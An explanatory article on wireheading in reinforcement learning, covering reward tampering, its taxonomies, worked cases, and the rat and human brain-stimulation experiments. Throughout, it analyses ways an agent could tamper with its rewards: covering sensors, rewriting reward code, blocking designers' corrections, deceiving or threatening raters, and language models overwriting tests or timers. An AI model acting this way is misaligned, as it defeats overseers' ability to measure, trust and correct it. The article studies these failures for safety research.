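# Wireheading: How Learning Agents Can Hijack Their Own Reward Signal, and Which Architectures Are Vulnerable

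## Reward signals, value functions and utility functions

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means raising a reward signal by interfering with the machinery that produces it, instead of doing the work the signal was meant to measure. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that designers arrange to be high when things go well. How vulnerable an agent is to wireheading depends on how its parts fit together, and several of those parts have confusingly similar names.

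The example throughout is a cleaning robot with a sensor that scans the floor of a room and reports how much dirt it detects. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the sensor reads zero, and 0 otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses a similar robot, which earns reward for not seeing any messes and could therefore earn it by closing its eyes.

### The learning loop

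At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For the robot this might be its position, its battery charge and the latest reading from the dirt sensor. The agent picks an action, such as driving forward or switching on the vacuum, and one step later it receives a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Learning changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

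What counts is reward over the long run. Charging the battery earns nothing in itself, but a robot with a flat battery cleans nothing. The usual measure is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step, as 0.9 on the step after that, and as about 0.39 on the tenth. An endless run of 1s adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most the robot can get. The formula includes rewards but not dirt, so the total is 10 whether the room stays clean forever or the sensor merely reads zero forever.

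The robot has no access to future rewards, so it learns to estimate them. The value function, V, assigns to each state an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow from it. A common way to learn it is the temporal-difference update, which corrects the estimate after every single step:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the estimate for the state the robot has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, V′ is the estimate for the state it has entered, and α is the learning rate, which scales each correction.

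Suppose one patch of crumbs remains in the room, and the estimate for that state is 4. The robot vacuums up the patch, the sensor reads zero, and the robot receives a reward of 1. The room is now clean, a state with an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the part in brackets is 1 + 5.4 − 4 = 2.4, which means the result was 2.4 better than the old estimate implied. V for the one-patch state rises by a tenth of that, from 4 to 4.24. The next time the robot goes from two patches to one, it uses the higher figure to update its estimate for the two-patch state. Over many runs, value spreads backwards from the reward to the states that tend to lead to it.

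### Signal, function and value

The reward signal is the number the robot receives at each step, here 1 or 0. The reward function is the rule that computes this number, in this case a line of code that returns 1 if the reading is zero. The value function is the set of learned estimates, including the 4.24 above. It changes with every step of learning, while the reward function stays as the designer wrote it. A robot sitting on its charger in a dirty room receives a reward of 0, but the value of that state may be high because a full battery will soon lead to a clean room.

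The owner also has a reward function in mind, which would reward clean floors rather than sensor readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this the intended reward function and distinguishes it from the implemented reward function, which runs on the machine and is the only one that produces numbers for the agent to learn from.

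*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a small program in which a reward formula is separate from the neural network that contains the policy and value function. The program's agent moves around a grid, picking up keys and opening doors. It has three "needs", each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows with time. The formula supplies part of the agent's reward, equal to the drop since the previous step in D, the sum of the squared needs. Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that sets all three needs to zero, which changes the formula's inputs but not the formula itself. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so taking this action immediately adds 0.75 to the reward.

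### Learning with and without a model of the world

The temporal-difference update doesn't require knowledge of how the world works. Methods like this are called model-free. They store what the agent has learned about reward from past experience and use it to choose actions. Model-based methods add a model that predicts which state and reward would follow an action, so the agent can test plans in simulation before it acts. Psychologists make much the same distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour.

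Suppose the robot also has a small arm for picking up toys, and there is a roll of tape on the floor. Taping over the sensor would make it read zero permanently, but a model-free robot has no way to work this out. It would have to tape over the sensor by accident during random exploration. Only then would it receive the 1s, and the update would raise its estimate for what it had just done, exactly as it does for vacuuming.

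A model-based robot could find the plan without having touched the tape, provided its model includes what tape does to sensors. Suppose cleaning the room brings the first reward on the twentieth step and taping brings it on the second. If the reading then stays at zero, cleaning is worth about 1.35 in discounted reward and taping is worth 9.

Whether the robot foresees this depends largely on what it has learned. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a model-based agent that cannot query the true reward function about imagined cases and has only a reward model learned from the rewards it has received. If clean floors and zero readings have always occurred together in the robot's experience, that experience fits "clean floors bring reward" just as well as "zero readings bring reward". A robot whose reward model has learned to associate reward with clean floors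 may correctly predict that the taped sensor will read zero and still predict no reward from it.

Model-based evaluation also takes vastly more computation than model-free prediction, and people seem to use it for only some of their decisions, according to *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* by Herd, Read and colleagues. They suggest that artificial agents combine the two methods. Quick model-free estimates would steer the agent's lines of thought, but actions would have to pass a full model-based evaluation, especially any that alter the agent's own motivation.

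### Where the goal sits

A model-based agent can score the futures it predicts by reward or by some other measure its designer chooses. The robot above chose the taping plan because it scored each future by predicted reward.

In a utility-based design, the goal is a separate component, a utility function that scores outcomes. The agent predicts the possible outcomes of each plan, weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, and takes the plan with the highest total. The robot's utility function might be minus the number of grams of dust on the floor. If there are 20 grams now, the taping plan scores −20, because the model predicts that the dust will still be there. A vacuuming plan that leaves 1 gram behind scores −1 and wins, even though the sensor would read zero under either plan. This advantage may not survive in a real machine, which learns about dust only through its sensors.

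The model-free robot has a reward function written in plain code, but it never consults that function when choosing actions. The code only produces the feedback that shapes the policy. Having such a function therefore does not by itself make a design explicitly utility-based.

An emergence-based architecture has no component that states the goal. If the robot runs on one large neural network from camera to motors, shaped by reward over millions of steps, the network contains connection strengths but no line that reads "keep the floor clean". Together, those connections produce the cleaning, which may consist of something like tendencies to approach crumbs, avoid stairs and head for the charger when the battery runs low, with no overall aim behind them. Herd and colleagues draw a similar contrast between an agent that represents an explicit goal and humans, who pursue a mix of goals implicit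 in the relative strengths of different rewards.

Most real systems mix the two. The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* falls somewhere in the middle. Its programmers build in a world model and a value function as separate structures and could locate each one in the computer's memory, but their contents are learned and may be impossible to interpret. The design includes planning from the start. According to the essay, planning may or may not arise in a model-free network, and if it does, its goal may or may not match the reward function.

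A present-day language model trained with reinforcement learning lies near the emergence-based end, because its developers do not build a utility function into it. They first train a neural network to predict text. Then the model writes answers or carries out tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The grader, which may be a program that runs tests or a second network trained on human judgements, is the reward function. The score is the reward signal, and the language model is the policy.

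Still, it is not at the end of the scale. A language model can write out a plan and reason about the consequences before acting, including the consequences for its score, so training that is model-free in form can produce a system with foresight. Its instructions also often state a goal explicitly, although they are only input, and the network learns how to respond to them through training. The location of the reward function can also vary. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies models that grade their own work, which can put the policy and part of the reward function in the same network.

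### Where the robot's reward channel can be reached

The reward channel is everything between the state of the world and the number the agent receives. Amodei and colleagues stress that this channel is always physical, because a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute even something as abstract as the score in a board game, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle gain access to it. In the cleaning robot, the channel runs from the lens of the dirt sensor to the memory location where the learning update reads r.

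Some of the weak points lie upstream of the reward function. Everitt and colleagues call interference here input tampering, because the rule stays intact and works on false information:

- In front of the lens, the robot could stick tape, or a photograph of a clean floor.
- Inside the sensor, it could change the calibration so that ordinary dirt no longer registers.
- On the cable to the computer, it could splice in a device that sends nothing but zeros.
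- In memory, where the reading waits for the reward function, it could overwrite the stored number. The action that resets the needs of Metoyer's agent works at this point.

The others lie at the reward function or just past it, and interference with them is reward-function tampering:

- In the code itself, the robot could rewrite the rule to return 1, or 1,000, whatever the reading.
- On the route by which people correct the rule, it could block an update from the manufacturer or send itself a forged one. If the owner's approval feeds into the reward, the owner is part of the channel as well, and the robot could deceive or pressure them.
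- At the output, it could overwrite the reward after the function has computed it and before the learning update reads it.

A robot's available actions determine which of these points it can tamper with. An arm is enough to cover the lens, but changing the code requires a network connection or some way to run programs. Tampering also has worse side effects at some points than at others. If the robot steers by the same sensor that feeds its reward function, putting tape on the lens also stops it from seeing where it is going. Everitt and colleagues observe that this gives an agent some reason to leave a shared sensor alone. Using a separate sensor for the reward function removes that reason.

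The value function lies outside the channel because the robot estimates it from rewards it has already received. If the robot overwrote the 4 in the crumb example with 1,000, it would receive no extra reward. At the next visit, the update would compare 1,000 with 1 + 5.4 and cut the estimate to about 901, and each later visit would lower it further. The update doesn't correct a forged reward in this way, because the forged reward enters as r and the estimates adjust to fit it.

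## What counts as wireheading

A robot that tapes over its own dirt sensor is wireheading by any account. Published definitions differ on whether the term also covers cases such as a boat that collects bonus points instead of racing, or an agent that charms the person who rates it.

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into reward-function tampering and input tampering, and define both in terms of the designer's assumptions. The designer of a reward function assumes that certain conditions will hold, and that under them the implemented function will match the intended one or come to match it. Typically, these conditions require that the agent not alter the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. Reward-function tampering occurs when the agent influences the reward function by breaking one of these conditions.

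The designer also assumes a relationship between the reward function's input and the facts that matter for the task. The designer allows for some variation in this relationship, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows a different part of the room. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship outside that allowed range.

### Tampering as a path in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw these situations as causal influence diagrams. A square stands for an action, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else. Arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest diagram, one arrow leads from the robot's action (vacuuming) to the state of the world (a cleaner floor), and another leads from that state to the reward.

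For reward-function tampering, they add a circle for the reward function as it stands at each step. The action now has arrows into both the state and the reward function, and both of these have arrows into the reward. That makes two routes:

- action → floor → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The owner benefits only from the first route. For input tampering, the extra circle stands for how observations depend on the world, and putting tape on the lens would change that dependence. The unwanted route is then action → lens → reading → reward.

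In their terminology, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises the reward it observes. This requires a path from one of the agent's actions, through that outcome, to a reward. Without a path the agent has no such goal, so a designer can try to remove the path. But a path does not guarantee that tampering will increase the reward. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

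In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The owner wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. One tile represents the user, and when the agent walks over it, the function switches to rewarding diamonds. Two other tiles hold the rewards for a rock and for a diamond, and stepping on either switches that reward between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. An agent that walked around the user and kept gathering rocks would also be tampering, even though it never changed either reward, because the designer assumed that it would not avoid the correction.

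In the input-tampering version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures stuck to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

### Six places to interfere

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, list the targets in more detail. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that stands outside its world and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. Then they move its parts into the world and ask what its actions could now alter. They find six things:

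- the reward signal
- the reward function
- the observation
- the observation function, which turns the state of the world into an observation
- the agent's belief about the state of the world
- the procedure that updates this belief

Whether a cleaning robot can raise its reward by tampering with its observations or beliefs depends on what the reward function takes as input. If the function had direct access to the state of the floor, faking an observation would gain the robot nothing. If the reward depends on the robot's observations, the robot can raise it by closing its eyes. Rewarding the robot for what it believes about the floor prevents this, since closing its eyes doesn't lead it to believe that the dirt is gone, but it could still raise its reward by editing the belief in its memory.

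They call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the world and none of the six items. Any other agent is partially embedded. For an environment q, write Π_D(q) for the policies a dualistic agent would choose and Π_P(q) for those the partially embedded agent would choose. The embedded agent is

- wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q), and
- strongly wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) and Π_P(q) have no policy in common.

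The condition has to hold in every environment except those where one of the two sets contains every possible policy. If our robot might vacuum or tape its sensor, the sets differ but overlap, and the robot is wirehead-vulnerable. If it would always tape the sensor, the sets have no policies in common, and the robot is strongly wirehead-vulnerable. Majha and colleagues write that they do not know a reliable way to tell the two classes of agent apart.

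The requirement about every environment is very demanding if read literally. A robot that tapes its sensor in nine houses but vacuums in the tenth, because the tape is too far away to be worth fetching, would not count as wirehead-vulnerable. Majha and colleagues concede that the definition is too broad in another respect, because it can include an agent that corrects its designer's mistakes. For example, a robot that wipes dust off its lens has changed its observation function, which a dualistic agent could never do. Everitt and colleagues' definition handles this case better, because the designer intended the lens to be clean.

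Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online guide, reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. It lists input tampering and reward-function tampering separately, though both are also wireheading in the broad sense.

### A narrow measurement channel

*Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) starts from examples. An AI that controls the weather has the task of raising air pressure, as measured by barometers. Armstrong counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its internal reward counter, alters the wire into the counter, threatens the people who decide what signal the wire carries, rigs every barometer in the world, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also raise the pressure, with terrible results,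 but Armstrong doesn't think this looks like wireheading.

Under the resulting definition, an agent is wireheading when, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates the "narrow measurement channel" intended to measure progress towards that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. The goal may be one that nobody has written down. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing the channel measures. Tampering with a barometer changes something tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide plan changes the atmosphere itself.

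This definition doesn't need a list of the agent's parts, so it can cover channels that nobody anticipated. Its weakness is that "narrow" is vague. Armstrong imagines the domes growing and merging until a single dome covers the planet, which would no longer be wireheading, and accepts that some cases in between must be unclear. One reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That prediction may be right, but the definition would still give no clear answer if an AI did build one.

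### Neighbouring failures

Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of true reward. The definition doesn't specify how the agent raises the proxy, so it covers both an agent that tapes over a camera lens and one that exploits a badly chosen reward formula.

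Exploiting a badly chosen reward while the channel stays intact is often called specification gaming. The reward function receives accurate information and applies its rule correctly, but the rule rewards the wrong thing. This differs from wireheading in practice because the two need different repairs. Africa and Ting argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that gaming calls for a better-specified reward, and wireheading for an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of the signal. For example, a better formula for measuring dirt would not fix a cleaning robot that has taped over its own lens.

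*Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that people now also use "reward hacking" for language models that cheat on a task given in their instructions, for instance by overwriting the tests that their code has to pass. A model that does this after training cannot be wireheading, because nothing is computing a reward for it to raise. If the tests supplied the reward during training, the same edit would be reward-function tampering.

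Honest sensor error can produce false rewards without any interference by the agent. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that finds it gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. They list this separately from an agent that hijacks its reward channel, but one formula covers both:

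observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

C_s is whatever distortion applies in that state. The formula records the discrepancy and leaves out who caused it.

The robot can't identify the false rewards from the numbers alone either. If it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 for baking cakes, showers may be good and cakes worthless, but the same observations are equally consistent with a world in which cakes are good, showers are worthless and both rewards are corrupt.

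The first accidental short circuit is a sensor error. If the robot then learns to return to the shower for the reward, its own action breaks the sensor each time, and the behaviour becomes input tampering in effect, whether or not the robot understands the wiring. By contrast, if a dirt sensor has never been able to detect dust on dark carpet, a robot that parks there is exploiting a flaw without changing how the sensor works. Under Everitt and colleagues' 2021 definitions, this is gaming, because the agent only visits a state that the reward function already scores too highly.

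Changing one's goals by self-modification is different from wireheading. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes rewriting the reward function from changing a terminal goal (something the agent pursues for its own sake), because the trained policy may be pursuing something other than reward. A robot whose policy is to head for crumbs will still head for crumbs just after it edits its reward code to return 1, though later learning may change that. A robot could also replace its policy with one for watering the plants and receive less reward than before, which would change its behaviour, and perhaps its goal, without being wireheading. The term fits agents that have no reward signal less well. Hibbard (2013) remarks in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that for them there is no precise analogy to the original experiments on rats.

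### Six cases

Suppose a robot's owner presses a button whenever the robot has done well, and the robot tapes the button down. This is wireheading, because the button was meant to signal the owner's judgement and no longer does. The robot has tampered with the input to the reward function, which still gives a reward of 1 while the button is down.

**A robot that covers its dirt sensor** is also tampering with its input, because the tape cuts the link between the sensor's reading and the dust on the floor. The sensor still accurately reports what is in front of it, which is now tape, but Everitt and colleagues consider only the relationship between the observation and the facts that matter for the task.

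In the racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* describes an agent that got a high score without finishing the race by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. This is gaming rather than wireheading, because the boat really hit the targets and the game counted them correctly, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Armstrong also thinks it is probably not wireheading, because the game contains little besides driving around and hitting targets. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if the same trick worked in a much richer game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect the running of a whole city. Under the causal definitions, there is no reason to treat the two games differently, since the score counter would be working as written in both.

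Metoyer's grid agent has a need that falls whenever it picks something up, so it can get more reward by dropping a key and picking it up again. Metoyer calls this farming and classes it as reward hacking. As in the boat example, the rewarded events really happen and the program records them correctly.

**A gripper between camera and object.** OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and learned from human judgements of its behaviour. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat this as gaming, and Africa and Ting also list it as reward hacking rather than wireheading. The best argument for this classification is that the evaluators already had trouble judging depth from this view, and the robot exploited that blind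 spot, much like the robot on the dark carpet. OpenAI's remedy was to add thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. But the hand also blocked the view, much like a photograph held in front of a lens. And since the evaluators' answers trained the reward function, fooling them was arguably a way of tampering with it. Gaming is still the slightly more natural label.

**An agent that persuades its human rater** may or may not be wireheading, depending on how it persuades. If it points out a real strength the rater had overlooked, it makes the rating more accurate. If it threatens the rater, or flatters until bad work gets top marks, it is wireheading because it has taken over the measurement. Much persuasion falls in between. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related case, an imaginary traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users' preferences. It could earn high reward by giving good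 directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. The researchers see no clear distinction between satisfying the users' preferences and shaping them.

### Where the line blurs

These verdicts depend heavily on what the designer meant the signal to measure. In the earlier post *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Armstrong describes an AI that earns reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. If the press was supposed to show that the AI was behaving well, this is wireheading. If instead the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the same behavior is not wireheading, because the AI has done what the developers wanted.

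Metoyer's agent can lower the stored numbers that its reward formula reads by re-grabbing the key or by using a special reset action. Metoyer programmed both routes, and the reset counts as tampering because he included it to represent tampering. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that a description of states, actions and rewards alone doesn't contain enough information to identify reward-function tampering. Somebody first has to label part of the environment as the reward function, such as the payment tiles in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

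A physical boundary can't replace the designer's intentions in defining wireheading. If we counted any interference with the robot's electronics as wireheading, we would miss tape on the lens and include a harmless recalibration for a new carpet. Moving the boundary doesn't help. The robot could tape its lens, hold up a photograph of a clean floor, pull a rug over the dirt, or spread a sheet across the entire room. In each case, the sensor reads zero and the dust stays where it was. By Armstrong's test, the sheet is probably not wireheading, because it is as big as the floor. By Everitt and colleagues' test, it probably is, because the reading no longer depends on the dust, unless the owner wanted the floor covered.

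Majha and colleagues have the same problem separating the state of the world from the agent's observation. They call it a difficult modelling choice and settle for a loose rule that observations are whatever part of the world directly affects the agent's sensors.

An agent that stands outside its world can still tamper with its inputs if the reward function depends on only partial information about that world. To tamper with the reward function or the signal, the agent must be part of the same environment as its own machinery. Ordinary actions may then be enough to reach that machinery. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploits of a flawed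 reward and exploits of a loosely constrained environment, and calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy". The Mario exploit is hard to classify because it would use a bug in the environment to change the score.

Readers of Alex Turner's essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* disagreed about a similar case. Someone had told an AI to speed up a program that computed a function, and the AI overwrote the timer to return zero. One commenter wasn't sure whether this was gaming or an attack on the reward itself. Another preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but granted that there are probably edge cases. If the timing code were part of the program that computed the reward, overwriting it would be reward-function tampering instead. Either way, it would be wireheading, provided the measured time fed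 a reward signal and the designer wanted a faster program.

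## The comparison with morphine and brain stimulation

Writers on AI often explain wireheading by comparing it to taking morphine, or to a rat pressing a lever that sends current into its own brain. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces the idea to rat experiments of the 1950s and counts morphine, heroin and even caffeine as human wireheading. According to Taylor's *Wireheading* (2012), the word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction.

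### The rats at McGill

In 1953 James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was putting electrodes into rats' brains to study a region involved in sleep. One electrode missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his account of what followed. The experimenters sent a mild current into the rat's brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back. By the second day they could lead it almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small current for each step in the right direction.

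Then they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of each arm. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there every time and never reached the food.

Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, published the first systematic experiment in 1954. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Each rat spent three hours a day in a box where pressing a large lever switched on the current, followed by 30 minutes in which the lever did nothing. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. There were 15 rats, with electrodes in different places. These are some of the results, as given in the revision notes SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical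 Stimulation*:

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area, near the front of the brain, gave the clearest effect. The two rats in the bottom row pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, which suggests that they found the current unpleasant. The table includes only one or two rats for most sites, so it is at best a rough guide to how the effect varies across the brain.

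The percentages also don't show how fast the rats pressed. The first rat given a lever pressed it about once every five seconds, or about 720 times an hour. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

Rats in later experiments pressed the pedal much faster. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that a rat receiving no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. The early presses happened mostly because the pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box. With current, he considered 200 presses an hour a clear sign of reward. The highest rates, from electrodes deep in the midbrain, reached 7,000 an hour.

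One worry was that the current forced the rats' muscles to keep pressing the pedal. Olds tested this with a maze that had the pedal at the far end. Hungry rats running for current ended up as fast as hungry rats running for food. Muscle spasms can't explain why the rats running for current got faster even on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day. Their average time on that run fell from over 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12.

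In another test, the rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal.

### Did the rats starve?

Olds's most famous record comes from a rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus, which pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then woke up and carried on at the same rate. The popular version of the story, in which the rats pressed the lever until they died, goes well beyond what Olds found. So does Yampolskiy's claim that self-stimulation completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and led to premature death.

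Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain behaved differently. One of them pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Olds took this as genuine satiation, which he didn't see with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

The starvation story has a real basis. Taylor cites a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg, a former student of Olds, and a colleague, in which rats could get both food and current for only a limited time each day. Some chose the current and went without food to the point of starvation. The time limit matters because a rat that pressed for current throughout the session had no chance to eat later. The experiment shows that rats could choose current over food even when the choice was fatal, but not that every rat with a lever and a full food bowl would starve.

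*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a more recent experiment in which rats had no choice about the stimulation. They received current continuously for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres where self-stimulation is especially vigorous. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. The researchers say this unambiguously refutes the idea that the rewarding effect overrides the need to eat.

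That seems too strong. These rats didn't have to do anything to get the current, so they lost none of it by eating. Similarly, if the cleaning robot received an extra reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did, then with a discount rate of 0.9 the value of every state would rise by 10 and the robot's preferences would stay the same. A reward affects which actions an agent chooses only if some actions bring more of it than others, as pressing a lever did in the older experiments.

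### People with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1950. In 1963 his group published a self-stimulation experiment in *Science* on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. According to Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, the man had a lever and a button, each connected to one of the electrodes, and the researchers kept changing the connections and the current. They expected him to behave much as animals had. The published report includes no statement that he consented or understood the purpose, and Koivuniemi and Otto consider the experiment a clear case of mind control.

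Some patients did press a lot. Taylor mentions a depressed man who stimulated himself 1,500 times an hour until the staff took the device away. Another of Heath's patients, described in 1972, protested when the researchers removed his unit and begged for a few more presses. In the case most like the rats, from 1986, a woman with an implant to treat pain found that it also gave her pleasure and spent whole days stimulating herself at home. She neglected her family and her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She also had a history of addiction, so it is hard to know how much of her behavior the electrode caused.

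Heath said that people did not stimulate themselves constantly as long as they were feeling good, and that the current produced a big response only when they were depressed. Taylor concludes from this that most people are content with a moderate amount and don't value more of it above their other goals. The evidence is thin, because it rests mainly on Heath's remark, which Taylor takes from a popular book, and Heath's patients were severely ill rather than a sample of the public. Still, the human record shows nothing like the uniform behaviour of rats with hypothalamic electrodes, and it contains few compulsive cases.

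It isn't clear that the patients enjoyed the stimulation. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that Heath reported varying degrees of sexual arousal, but never orgasm, in 54 patients after septal stimulation, and that researchers disagree about whether such stimulation gave pleasure or only a craving for more.

### What morphine does

Morphine acts chemically on some of the same circuits. A group of neurons in the midbrain releases dopamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pursuing rewards. Other neurons normally inhibit these dopamine neurons. Morphine binds to opioid receptors on the inhibitory neurons and reduces their activity, so the dopamine neurons fire more. Cocaine has a similar effect, but by blocking the reabsorption of dopamine after its release.

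An electrode may act at a different point. According to Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, current in the medial forebrain bundle mainly excites thick, insulated fibres that do not carry dopamine, because dopamine fibres are thin and harder to trigger. In the older explanation, the thick fibres pass the signal on to the dopamine cells. Pallikaras and Shizgal favour a newer model in which both kinds of fibre send reward signals along separate routes that meet further on.

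Morphine and brain stimulation do interact, though. *Heroin and its metabolites*, a review, reports that heroin and morphine both make rats more ready to stimulate their own lateral hypothalamus. Rats didn't become tolerant to this effect of morphine even after several weeks of intermittent, increasing doses.

### Wanting without liking

In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a theory of addiction that separates "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. They use quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system increasingly sensitive, while "liking" may stay the same or fall. This differs from the usual assumption that an addict takes a drug because it feels good.

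"Liking" and "wanting" appear to depend on different brain systems. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the "liking" circuit as small and easily disrupted. It consists of a few tiny "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify pleasures such as a sweet taste, and it does not include the large dopamine system that produces "wanting". The review suggests that this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

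Some critics objected that the pleasure of drugs often doesn't decline in addicts. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* replies that the theory never required a decline, only a growing gap between wanting and liking, which occurs if wanting rises while liking stays the same. There is little objective evidence that people become tolerant to drug euphoria, although clinicians widely believe they do.

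The rat experiments are less informative about pleasure than they first appear, because Olds measured how often a rat pressed the lever and how much pain it would put up with, and both are measures of wanting. That makes the comparison with machines somewhat better. A reinforcement learner has something like wanting, in the sense that its estimates of future reward push it towards some actions and away from others, and this doesn't require anything like liking.

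### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish modeled part of this account mathematically in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. He built on the discovery that a monkey's dopamine neurons fire in a burst when it receives juice unexpectedly. Once a light reliably precedes the juice, the neurons fire in response to the light and no longer to the juice. This pattern closely resembles the behavior of the bracketed error term in the temporal-difference update, usually written δ.

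For a natural reward, learning makes δ shrink. Redish's idea was that a drug produces a dopamine surge directly, so that δ stays positive however well the animal has learned to expect the drug. On trials with the drug, his model uses

δ = max(γ(R + V′) − V + D, D)

R is the natural reward on entering the next state, V′ is the estimated value of that state, V is the estimate for the state just left, and D is the size of the drug's surge. (Here γ also discounts the reward, because the reward belongs to the next state. The cleaning robot's update left r undiscounted, but the difference is not important.) The model takes the larger of the two quantities, so δ can never fall below D.

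If the learning rate is 0.1, γ is close to 1, and the next state leads to no further reward (V′ = 0), then a natural reward of 1 gives δ = 1 − V. The estimate V starts at 0 and rises in shrinking steps to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over the first three trials. After 50 trials it is above 0.99, and it levels off near 1.

If a drug with D = 1 replaces the natural reward, δ on the first trial is the larger of 1 − 0 and 1, which is 1, and V rises to 0.1. On the second trial, δ is the larger of 0.9 and 1, which is again 1. V keeps rising by 0.1 per trial and would reach 10 after 100 trials and 100 after 1,000. By then the model's addict would choose the drug over almost any natural reward.

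The max causes the problem, because without it δ would be 1 − V and the drug would behave exactly like a natural reward of 1.

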